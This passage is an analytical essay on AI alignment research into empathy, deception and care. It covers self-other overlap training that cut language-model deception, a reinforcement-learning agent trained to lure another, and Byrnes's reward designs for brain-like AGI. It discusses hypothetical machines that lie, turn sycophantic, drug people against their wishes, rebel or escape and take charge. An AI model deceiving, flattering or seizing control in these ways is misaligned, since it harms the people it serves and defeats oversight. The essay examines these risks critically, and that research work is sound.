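These models became less deceptive in a narrow situation, but that is different from caring about Bob. A kind person might well lie to a burglar to protect the householder, whom the story leaves out. A model that tells Bob where the jewels are acts like Barbara Herman's helper at the museum's back door, who out of sympathy helps a stranger with a heavy load that may be stolen art.

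The training prompts also closely resemble the test. Both involve Bob, a theft and the choice of a room to recommend. When the researchers renamed the burglar Oliver, replaced "steal" with "want" or reworded the question, the average rate of deception still fell from 57% to 12% in Mistral and from 98% to 10% in Gemma. But when they changed both the name and the goal, Mistral still deceived Oliver 37% of the time, compared with 60% before training. The effect therefore depends partly on the wording, at least in Mistral, the smallest model.

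Suppose Bob had come for the cheap umbrella he left behind, and the model wanted the necklace. If the model treated Bob exactly as it treats itself, it would send him to the necklace. The burglar test can't reveal this mistake, because there Bob and the model want the same thing. The "Perspectives" check is reassuring about beliefs, but it doesn't test whether the model tracks different wants. Cialdini's students could feel merged with a brother and still know which of them needed a bed. We would want similar evidence for the networks before concluding that overlap improves, or even preserves, their recognition of what others want.

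A second experiment by the same researchers makes overlap look even less like care. A red agent didn't know which of two landmarks was the goal, so it followed a blue agent that did. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, then added the overlap penalty while still rewarding the deception. The blue agent then behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

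Here, though, "self" meant the blue agent's activations when the red agent was out of range, and "other" meant its activations when the researchers altered its input to put the red agent nearby. The blue agent could minimise this penalty by ignoring the red agent completely, though a second penalty kept its movements from changing too much. Ignoring the red agent would stop the blue agent from leading it into a trap, but also from going back for it. The researchers could also use overlap to tell honest agents from deceptive ones with at least 94% accuracy. That may be useful for catching deception, but an agent that only wants to reach the goal has little reason to pay attention to others, so it could have high overlap without any concern for them.

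*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes a test that is closer to measuring care, in which the experimenter steadily increases what an agent must give up to do a good act and sees how much it will accept. An agent that helps to get something in return should stop when it would lose more than it gains. Some agents are insensitive to losses of every kind, so the experimenter should also increase the sacrifice required for morally neutral behaviour and compare the two. This test wouldn't distinguish Kant's dutiful helper from a sympathetic one, but it would exclude many agents that are merely polite. The language models that advised Bob lost nothing by being honest, because the jewels existed only in the prompt.

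### Why it might generalise, and why it might not

Carauleanu and colleagues mainly hope that the method will stop a more capable model from appearing well behaved in training while privately pursuing something else. They argue that reducing the distinction between self and other during safety training could make this deception harder to maintain. Larger models also tend to reason more coherently, so the pressure to be consistent might carry honesty learned in one context into others. The treasure hunt results fit this, but the three models differed in more than size, and none had a long-held hidden goal. The researchers named models with such goals, called "sleeper agents", as something to test next.

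They considered two ways the training might fail. A model might deceive itself, so that it sincerely told Bob something false, though they pointed out that false beliefs would probably make it worse at other tasks. Or it might learn to respond oddly to the prompts used in training. They suggested adding paraphrases and translations to prevent this.

They also suggested increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's, which sounds much more like adoption. But the squared difference is the same whichever representation changes, so an assistant could reduce it either by coming to want what Ben wants or by assuming that Ben wants what it wants. Someone would need to hold the representation of Ben's wants fixed and check that it was accurate to begin with.

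In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) objected that the method is driven mainly by intuition and depends on correctly finding where a network represents itself and others. The criticism is fair, because Carauleanu's team chose one layer in each model and assumed that replacing "Bob" with "you" would isolate the right difference. In Gemma, deception fell sharply, but overlap didn't change in the layers they first measured. They then looked at the attention layers and found an increase there. This was reasonable, because they had applied the penalty to the output of an attention layer, but a measure chosen after the first one showed no change is weaker evidence that overlap caused the honesty.

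Carauleanu's team could reply that a method is easier to apply to large models if it doesn't require a detailed understanding of the network. That would be a strong advantage if the method worked reliably. Comparing it with ordinary training on honest answers would help, since that is a much stronger baseline than a polite request.

### Frog, Toad and the units they share

Researchers can also look for overlap in networks that nobody has trained to have it. Some brain cells in monkeys, called mirror neurons, fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for something similar in small networks trained on a game called Frog and Toad.

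The two players lose energy as they cross rough ground. A player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player gives it energy. The screen moves forward only if both players do, so Frog benefits from rescuing Toad. Wyrick generated about six million game positions, labelled each with roughly the best move for Frog (hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help), and trained networks to predict the label.

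Wyrick then measured how much each unit's activity rose when Frog was stuck and how much it rose when Toad was stuck. The smaller of the two increases was the unit's mirror score, so a unit that responded only to Toad scored zero. Averaging these scores over all units gave an index for the whole network.

In one network that chose the labelled move 92% of the time, four of the 17 units in the first layer responded to both Frog's distress and Toad's. Wyrick found that their signals converged on a unit in the second layer that mainly triggered the leap, a move that carries Frog over the rough ground and saves Frog's own energy. If this is empathy, it leads to something more like personal distress than sympathy.

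Two other units in the second layer led to helping. One got all its positive input from units that responded differently to Toad's distress and Frog's. The other combined input from these units and three of the mirror units, and Wyrick interpreted it as a counterpart of affective empathy (shared feeling). But its strongest input also came from a unit that responded specifically to Toad. Helping in this network seems to have depended on distinguishing Toad's distress from Frog's.

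The index also peaked early in training, soon after a network had become fairly good at the game, and then declined, as we would expect from Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta. Wyrick took the early peak as a sign that shared representations are most useful while a network still has to be flexible, which is also possible.

The labels specified when the network should help, and helping was a good strategy for Frog. So the experiment shows that small networks can develop shared representations of distress, but it provides little evidence about whether those representations motivate a network to help when helping doesn't benefit Frog.

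### Working out who else is there

Wyrick's network had a fixed code for Toad, and Carauleanu's prompts named Bob, so neither system had to work out which things were agents. A robot in a street has to work out which of the moving things around it want anything. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan asked how a machine could tell that an apple falling off a table didn't mean to fall.

Their answer, close to Adam Smith's, is that the machine uses itself as a model. They first trained an agent to collect food in a small grid, then gave a copy of what it had learned to a new system as a template for how agents perceive and act. The new system watched a grid with two moving objects, an agent trained to reach the lower-left edge and a decoy that moved at random.

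The system predicted what would happen next by assuming that an agent somewhat like itself was choosing what to do. It adjusted its guesses about what that agent perceived, expected and valued until its predictions matched what happened. Random movement is hard to explain in this way, so the decoy should have had little influence on what the system learned. When the system then played the edge game itself, it did far better than chance after 35 rounds and nearly as well as the agent it had watched.

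This is more ambitious than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a record of what a known agent did. But the grid was tiny, there was only one real agent to find, and that agent had the same basic design as the template. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works when the agent and template are less alike. A machine that recognises agents by their resemblance to itself could fail to recognise some people as agents.

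The test also measured imitation. A system that had learned only to want what the other agent wants would itself head for the edge, like the robot that watched someone make coffee and wanted a cup. Kuhn and colleagues plan to combine the machine's own way of acting with that of the agents it finds. They write the combination as a function, f, but haven't yet specified it, so most of the questions about weight remain open.

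### Maximising Ben's reward

Hewson's *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) defines kindness as a motive to maximise another individual's reward, but leaves for later much of the work of recognising what others want. Hewson worried that companies might give models motives such as curiosity or a desire for influence, then train them only to look kind, and thought a motive for kindness could counteract this.

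The proposed algorithm works on conversations. Suppose Ben writes to a model:

1. The model writes a reply.
2. The model also writes what it thinks Ben would say next.
3. The program swaps the names, so that Ben's imagined message appears to come from the model.
4. The program calculates the reward the model would have received in Ben's place, and trains the model to increase it.

Hewson reported no experiment, and acknowledged that the method has to assume that everyone has the same goals as the model. The robot that imagined itself in the cat's place made the same assumption, but it is stranger here because part of the reward comes from people's ratings of an assistant's answers. Ben would count as doing well when his next message resembled a good answer from an assistant. The same network also generates Ben's imagined message, so training might simply teach it to imagine messages that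 earn more reward.

Hewson also noted that the method considers only the person in the conversation, who might ask the model to harm somebody else. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) extended the goal to the total future reward of everyone the model knows about, with later rewards counting for less. Hewson proposes that machines develop theory of mind in stages, beginning with control of their own movements. The approach still assumes that other people's rewards have much in common with the model's own.

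### Prediction without concern

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) kept recognition and concern separate so that they could switch on either one alone. They used *active inference*, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty and bring about outcomes it prefers.

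Their agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent values a move at

(1 − λ) × (own expected points) + λ × (partner's expected points)

This λ runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1 in Edgeworth's formula. Each agent can also keep many candidate descriptions of its partner, including how much the partner cares about others, and give more credence to those that better predict the partner's moves.

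If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. In the simulations, agents with equal concern for each other cooperated in 53% of rounds at λ = 0.4 and 83% at λ = 0.5.

Pairs that modelled each other but had no concern (λ = 0) never cooperated in the same round. Pairs that modelled each other equally well and had a λ of 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. Better knowledge of a cooperative partner helped a little when an agent was nearly undecided. At λ = 0.4, for example, it raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53%.

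This comparison illustrates the two-part view clearly but is only weak evidence for it. Its agents looked just one move ahead, and within a single round a selfish player always does better by defecting. In another simulation, where the partner copied the agent's previous move, an agent with a λ of only 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered one move and 95% when it considered two. Even a completely selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with such a partner. If the partner is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next time earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. So an agent that cooperates may be concerned for its partner or may just be planning ahead.

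The caring agents were also easy to exploit. Paired with a selfish partner, an agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating and ended about five points a round behind. It did the same with a partner that always defected, although it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It kept cooperating because, by its formula, getting nothing while its partner gets 5 is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, and defecting is worth only 1.

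Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, and it stayed fixed whatever an agent learned about its partner. They suggest letting an agent adjust its concern according to how much its partner seems to care. That would protect it from cheats, but an agent that cared only about those who cared back would also abandon a newborn baby or a patient in a coma.

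## 2024–2026: Designing a reward for sympathy and a reward for approval

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma cared about their partners because researchers set the value of λ in a formula. When a system learns its goals from experience, its programmers choose what to reward, but any concern for other people has to develop in training. Kaj Sotala suggested in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* that kindness needs only one extra component. Steven Byrnes asked what that component was, and has since made probably the most detailed attempt to answer the question.

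Byrnes trained as a physicist and is a research fellow at Astera. His answer concerns *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical future artificial general intelligence that learns as he thinks the human brain does, by reinforcement learning combined with a detailed model of the world. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he assumes that some group has already built an AGI of this kind, and that it pursues its reward with no regard for anybody. In this scenario, other groups are at most a year or two behind, attempts to stop such work have failed, and the programmers ask him what reward function they should write.

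He doesn't intend the proposal for today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that developers can easily get these models to behave helpfully because they learn largely by imitating people, and he doesn't expect them to develop into AGI. If they do, the problem changes, because language models already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, as he accepts in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). A reinforcement learner with nobody to imitate would want approval only if someone wrote that into its reward.

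The human half of the theory is also unconfirmed. In 2024, Byrnes proposed that a handful of connected groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce both compassion and spite. These groups are hypothetical. He argues for them mostly on the grounds that they would explain a lot of everyday behaviour, which is weak support because he designed the theory to fit familiar facts. He admits that two, three or seven separate circuits could equally well be responsible.

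### The spider behind the sofa

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes rewards from desires. A reward is a signal inside the brain, produced by innate drives, which are circuits that evolution built. Cheese isn't itself a reward, but eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse. A desire is learned. When a reward arrives, whatever the mouse was thinking of just beforehand starts to seem good in itself, so the mouse comes to want cheese. If cheese stopped triggering rewards, the mouse would soon stop wanting it.

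In these terms, adoption is a learned desire for another person to do well. A programmer can't write that desire directly into a learning machine, so they have to find a reward that will produce and sustain it.

Byrnes thinks his circuit does this in people. Its effect depends on whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
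|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: their liking feels good and their dislike feels bad |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight |

Schadenfreude Reward is close to what Hume called malice. Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of a machine by fixing the machine's setting at "friend". He argues that the machine wouldn't need spite to stand up to a bully, because sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough. But he worries that leaving out a major human emotion could disrupt the brief simulations of other people's feelings that sympathy depends on. One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suspected that the two rows can't be separated, because whatever produces friendship also tends to produce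 enmity.

The rewards for sympathy and approval both have to work when the other person is out of sight. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a spider. A genome can equip an animal with a detector for big spiders and make the sight of one unpleasant. That detector can't respond to a spider that has crawled behind the sofa, because the animal can no longer see it. The hidden spider resembles the visible one only in what the animal knows about it.

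Suppose the animal's learning system detects this resemblance but its reward function doesn't. The hidden spider seems bad for a while, but no penalty follows, so the animal learns that hidden spiders are fine. It could even avoid the penalty for visible spiders by closing its eyes. Byrnes had used the same reasoning in his tofu example to argue that a learner would lose interest in Ahmed's lunch.

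His solution is for the reward function itself to generalise. A predictor inside it learns which thoughts go with spiders, and sends a real penalty whenever the animal has one of those thoughts. The fear lasts because each new penalty reinforces it. If sympathy works the same way, you can go on feeling bad about a friend's illness even when she is in another country.

### Ann crosses the road

Because Sympathy Reward depends on what we are thinking, it can fail even if the circuit works perfectly. Suppose Ann walks past a man shivering in a doorway. Byrnes's list in *Social drives 1* gives five reasons why she might not feel sorry for him:

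- She is reading a message on her phone and doesn't think about him.
- She notices him but doesn't see him as a person, perhaps because she is looking at his sores and not at his face.
- She sees him as an enemy, so his suffering pleases her.
- He seems unimportant. Byrnes thinks that the jolt of bodily arousal we feel on seeing someone multiplies our sympathy, and the man gives Ann hardly any.
- She thinks he is all right when he isn't.

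Ann also has an incentive not to help. She finds the man's suffering unpleasant, and she can end that feeling by buying him a hot meal or, more easily, by crossing the road. She might also decide that he is used to the cold. So the reward that makes her want to help also encourages her to look away, and to believe whatever lets her do so with a clear conscience. On this theory, recognition and adoption aren't independent, because people who would find another's suffering painful have a reason not to recognise it.

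Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever keeps looking. He suggests that anxiety can hold our attention against our will, that love and a general interest in people play a part, and that we enjoy imagining how compassionate we would seem to others.

Cameron's finding that people tend to avoid empathy fits this account well. Batson's results fit it less well, since women who felt concern for Elaine seldom walked away, and avoiding guilt or disapproval didn't seem to explain why people helped. Byrnes could reply that those experiments couldn't detect the faint pleasure of seeing oneself as kind, but a pleasure that faint would be hard to detect in any experiment.

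Sympathy Reward also depends on Ann's beliefs about the man, not his actual condition, so a deceptive pill like the one that could persuade her Ben was sober would trigger it. But she has learned to want the man to be warm, so she might refuse the pill. A designer would need that desire to prevail reliably, and people's habit of crossing the road suggests that it often doesn't.

Other people can exploit the reward too. If a machine cares how you feel, you can get what you want from it by looking miserable. Byrnes also thinks Bloom's complaint about partiality applies to the reward.

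### Ben refuses a perfect drug

Byrnes thinks a powerful machine with Sympathy Reward as its only motive would still be dangerous, even if it always noticed people, saw them as friends and judged their feelings correctly. His reason is that the reward depends on how people feel, not on whether they get what they want.

In a hypothetical case, Ben is offered a drug that would keep him blissfully happy for the rest of his life, with no side effects. He refuses because he has only just got sober and wants to be clear-headed when his daughter visits, even if the visit goes badly, and the machine fully understands this.

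Suppose Ben gets 5 points of pleasure from an ordinary day and would get 10 from a day on the drug. If the machine held him down and injected him, his terror would subtract 20 points, once. The drug would make up for that in four days. A machine that planned more than four days ahead would therefore inject him, unless it found a better option, such as avoiding the terror by putting the drug in his tea. It has recognised what Ben wants, but it treats his refusal only as a source of unpleasantness to keep short.

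A weak machine with the same motive would look like a good friend. It couldn't make the drug or overpower Ben, so it would cook him dinner and ask about his daughter.

We might try capping the machine's reward once Ben reached, say, 8 points. The machine would then gain nothing by pushing him higher, but the drug would still be the most dependable way to keep him at 8. Byrnes imagines a machine of this kind strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replacing people with whatever matter feels pleasure most efficiently. He doesn't think this is the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would reject it.

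Byrnes says he doesn't know how to apply the obvious remedy, which is to reward a brain-like AGI for giving people what they want, or would want if they knew more. That goal is complicated, and he has ideas only for goals that are fairly simple, that programmers can check immediately, or that relate to people's feelings. If he is right, designers can't yet build a machine that adopts others' wants as the two-part view requires, and have to approximate one by combining rewards.

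### What approval is supposed to add

Byrnes thinks people feel the same pull towards drugging Ben. In his view, sympathy gives us some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and it once gave doctors a reason to perform lobotomies. We mostly don't do such things, because Approval Reward gives us a stronger motive not to.

According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Approval Reward is strongest when you are with someone and paying attention to each other. Like the fear of spiders, it spreads to imagined cases. You feel a little of it when you do something your friends would admire if they knew, and Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day. He argues that pride in one's honesty or helpfulness grows out of these moments. For example, someone saving up for a car gives up pleasures now,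 but she also enjoys being the kind of person who saves.

In Ben's case, the timing of the approval matters most. If the machine wants Ben to approve of it next month, it has good reason to drug him, because a blissful Ben will approve of everything. Byrnes wants the machine to be put off as soon as it considers the plan. The machine would imagine how Ben would look at it if he caught it stirring the drug into his tea, and find the thought unpleasant enough to stop.

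Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce this. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would break them when nobody was looking. The human reward function differs because it responds to our thoughts as well as our actions.

He also thinks that Approval Reward explains most of our higher-order desires. When someone wants candy but wishes he didn't, his friends would usually admire that wish. On this account, Ben's wish not to want the drink may come more from the people he looks up to than from any deeper or better-informed part of him. That would weaken the case for ranking the wish above his craving, because if he looked up to his old drinking companion, he might have wished for a higher tolerance for alcohol instead.

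### Whose feelings set it off

Byrnes's first worry about this design is that the machine will have the wrong moral circle. He thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. These reliably respond to our families and not to bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who thought of bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post.

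A machine could err by being as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria, or by diverting resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example of misplaced concern is Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the language model LaMDA.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests using ordinary machine learning to build detectors for human faces and voices, tuned to respond to people but not animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and according to the paper, people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. This gives little protection to a battery hen, because making her comfortable costs money. Schopenhauer would have objected that her suffering matters whether or not anyone is willing to pay to relieve it.

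Even among humans, a detector for faces and voices could favour whoever the machine happens to see or hear, as the students favoured Sheri Summers. One reader raised the possibility of a machine that counts everybody but gives less weight to people who are further away, geographically or ideologically. Such a machine might serve one country's security and give foreigners almost no weight. The reader compared this to a force that weakens with distance, and pointed out that the designers would have to choose how quickly it weakens, a choice that Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy also left open.

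### Good behaviour without equals

Byrnes's second worry is that approval might keep a machine honest only when the others it deals with are about as strong as it is and can catch it out and shame it. People mostly deal with each other under these conditions. Byrnes presents his long argument with himself about this as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from the theory that people act mainly to gain prestige. A very powerful machine that wanted admiration could brainwash us into adoring it, then alter our brains so that we could adore it more. Even honesty may depend on fear. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A more capable machine could think of lies that nobody would ever uncover, so imagining being caught would deter it less.

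The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this kind of pride gives nobody a reason to seize power. The pessimist replies that imagined judges need support from real ones, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or when nobody can stop them. As a counterexample, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's political opponents might disagree, and the optimist concedes that his power wasn't absolute.

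The optimist's best argument draws on Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about people catching him in a lie even if they wouldn't mind much, but he happily contradicts people in public when he is sure he is right, knowing it will annoy them. So he seems to take pride in being honest and correct, which is different from fearing disapproval. A reader replied that this confidence may include an expectation that others will eventually agree with him.

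Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquired them in the right way. His evidence is his own introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most, so it can't support much confidence about people in general, let alone machines.

Another reader asked whether a machine could cheat. People can't easily rewrite the part of their mind that approves of them or fool other people for long, but a powerful AI might do both. Byrnes agreed that he had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work on AGI, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

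A third reader claimed to have already done something like this, by replacing the imagined observer whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose. They said they began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves, which had almost never happened before, and that the deaths of loved ones had barely affected them since. We can't check the story, but if it is roughly true, imagined approval keeps people good only while they imagine a suitable judge. A machine that could edit itself would have more freedom to pick a convenient judge.

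### Getting to bliss slowly

Byrnes's third worry is that the machine's desire for bliss will eventually prevail despite its virtues. A machine that wants everyone on the drug but takes pride in respecting social norms won't drug Ben's tea, but it might gradually shift the norms. Drugs for grief could become normal, then drugs for ordinary sadness, until after a few decades refusing them seemed eccentric. This could happen without the machine ever breaking a rule or even intending the result.

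The optimist objects that this assumes the machine would exercise its virtues unintelligently. A machine that cared about respecting people would notice that it was steering their culture, and would disapprove. The pessimist thinks this reply is inconsistent, since the virtues were supposed to be safe because they didn't aim at long-term results. The optimist replies that the machine could care about its whole life, and want to be both considerate now and a good influence on the future. The pessimist points out that these two aims will sometimes conflict.

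The optimist then argues that the right balance must exist. A strong enough Sympathy Reward would make the machine pursue bliss ruthlessly, and a weak enough one would have no effect, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this, though nobody knows what the right strength is.

The pessimist gives up too easily, because a machine can have enough sympathy to cook Ben dinner but not enough to drug him. Suppose the machine's sympathy has strength s. Cooking dinner would bring Ben 5 points of pleasure and take the machine 1 point of effort, so it cooks only if 5s is above 1, which means s must be above 0.2. Drugging him would bring him 50 points of pleasure but reduce the machine's pride by 30, so it refrains only if 50s is below 30, which means s must be below 0.6. Both conditions hold when s is between 0.2 and 0.6.

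If the machine invents a drug ten times as good, it holds back only if s is below 0.06, and at that strength it won't cook either. No setting then works unless its pride becomes correspondingly harder to overcome. That might happen, since drugging a million people seems more shameful than drugging one, but the designers would have to make sure of it. A setting tested on a weak machine could be wrong for a stronger one.

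The optimist's other evidence is that people have both motives and don't force each other into machines that simulate a happy life. The pessimist suspects that human culture is slowly moving toward such machines anyway. The optimist answers that culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant AI could plan ahead to protect what it values. This answer may be right, but it relies on the concentration of power that made the second worry so serious.

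Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could easily happen in practice. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a safe AI's motives needn't closely resemble ours, but it faces the same worry. It concedes that an AI with some long-term goals could find a harmful plan that all its other scruples happen to allow, and that it is harder to predict how alien motives will carry over to new situations.

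### Being honest and seeming honest

A machine that wants approval still has to learn what to be proud of. Byrnes describes two routes to such pride, with the example of a man who becomes proud of being a wine connoisseur. In the *person-first* route, the man has friends who admire connoisseurs. In the *desire-first* route, he loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then feels proud to be like them.

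Designers could easily use the person-first route by choosing whose approval the machine wants. If they choose a person named Hugh, he will approve when the machine is honest, but also when it only seems honest. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn because it affects Hugh's immediate reaction. The machine would therefore become sycophantic and would probably lie.

Approval is also a poor guide to how much someone has helped. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* discusses the observation that people who get involved with a problem but don't fully solve it often attract more blame than those who never got involved. A helper who fails but sobs about it on live television may still get credit. A machine that learned from such reactions might put a lot of effort into displaying distress.

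Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, at least for honesty. Designers would give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. It should then come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way. Any capable machine will want to avoid confusion for its own purposes, but pride in truthfully sharing what it knows would be useful to everyone else.

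He can't yet fully explain how enjoyment turns into pride. It may partly come from one thought carrying over into another, so that when something excites us, it also seems to us to excite the people we are talking to. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that others share our tastes, but a clever machine would soon correct that belief. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk that doesn't need a false belief, but is still quite uncertain. The pessimist he imagines calls the whole arrangement a terrifying Rube Goldberg machine. His optimist is encouraged that studying people turned up an idea nobody would otherwise have thought of, and hopes there is a simpler version.

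### Writing the code

To build any of this, programmers would first need to know which of the machine's internal concepts stand for human emotions, so that the reward function could refer to them. They could give the machine emotions of its own and let it use those as a guide, or they could have it watch a lot of video and then search its internals for concepts such as fear and delight. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. A thorough account of how human emotions work would help with either approach, but nobody has one.

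The machine would also have to use these concepts when it dealt with people, so he would make paying attention to them mildly rewarding. It could develop sympathy by watching YouTube, but the people in a video aren't thinking about the viewer, so for approval it would have to talk to live humans. Programmers could choose whom it admired by having it recognise particular people on video. He notes that parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire in this way.

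Designers would then have to decide how long to keep correcting the machine. Suppose they teach it honesty by labelling its statements as honest or dishonest. If they never stop, the machine will eventually do things the labels weren't designed for, such as communicating through some new technology, and it will learn to earn good labels without being honest. If they do stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he thinks designers should mostly keep correcting, because people are already in that position.

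Designers face a similar choice about moral values in general. If they permanently fix a value, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they may prevent moral progress and make the system brittle. If they don't, they can't predict what the machine will want after it has thought for a few years. Again, he would mostly leave the values free to change and rely on the machine's foresight to preserve those it considers important.

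### The disagreeable nerd

Byrnes currently favours using all this to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have something like human social instincts, but without the spite and with an unusually strong urge to work out what is true and tell people. It could read every book and website but not act on the world. Its job would be to think about how to protect everyone from dangerous AI and discuss the options with us.

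The machine would therefore advise people and leave the decision to them, so it would matter less whether it weighed everyone's wants correctly. It would still need a fair idea of what people care about, or it might recommend a plan without mentioning the part they would hate. Byrnes hopes that the machine's social instincts would prevent that.

Byrnes admits that the machine sounds a lot like him, and that he may like it partly because of this. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the other plans are worse. The machine might be stumped, or wrong, since disagreeable nerds don't agree with one another either. It might also be right but find that nobody believes it. Being very persuasive would help with that, but would make any mistake in its motives more dangerous. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and take charge, and if it cared too little,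 it wouldn't concentrate on what was important. Byrnes thinks a level of concern between these is possible because some people seem to have found it.

He considered a helpful assistant instead, and rejected it. Most people don't think it's helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to differ, so an assistant that took pride in being helpful would tend to flatter people. He also considered a machine that would solve the problem by itself, but he expects it would make itself a dictator, though with luck a benevolent one.

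One reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* thought that designers could train an AI to dislike risk instead of making it care about people. The AI would dislike risk so much that it would take a small, guaranteed payment over a gamble on ruling the world. If this worked, an AI could behave well without adopting anyone's wants, which would count against the competence reading of the two-part view.

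Byrnes replied with an example in which an AI has to advise people on stopping a rival's dangerous system. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success and disaster otherwise. It can give honest advice, which saves everyone only if people believe it. Or it can give pleasing but useless advice, which earns it $500 today but leads to disaster later. Honest advice is better for the AI than rebelling only if people are more than 50% likely to believe it. The more the AI values a guaranteed $500, the more it gains from giving the pleasing advice.

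The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but answered that people could let the AI act without their permission, so it wouldn't have to persuade them. Whether that kept everyone safe would depend on how much of an advantage attack had over defence. Byrnes objected that people would then have released an AI that didn't care about them and could take what it wanted without risk. The reader disagreed, arguing that an AI trained this way would stay just as averse to risk however rich it became, and would cooperate as long as cooperating was at least as safe as rebelling.

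Byrnes plans to study human personality next. Some people sincerely want the truth while others tell their listeners what they want to hear, and he suspects this is largely because the strength of innate drives varies from person to person. Knowing which drives matter would give him a better idea of what to write in the reward function. A reader who had looked into the subject warned him that there is little research connecting personality to genes or the brain, and that he might have to start almost from scratch.
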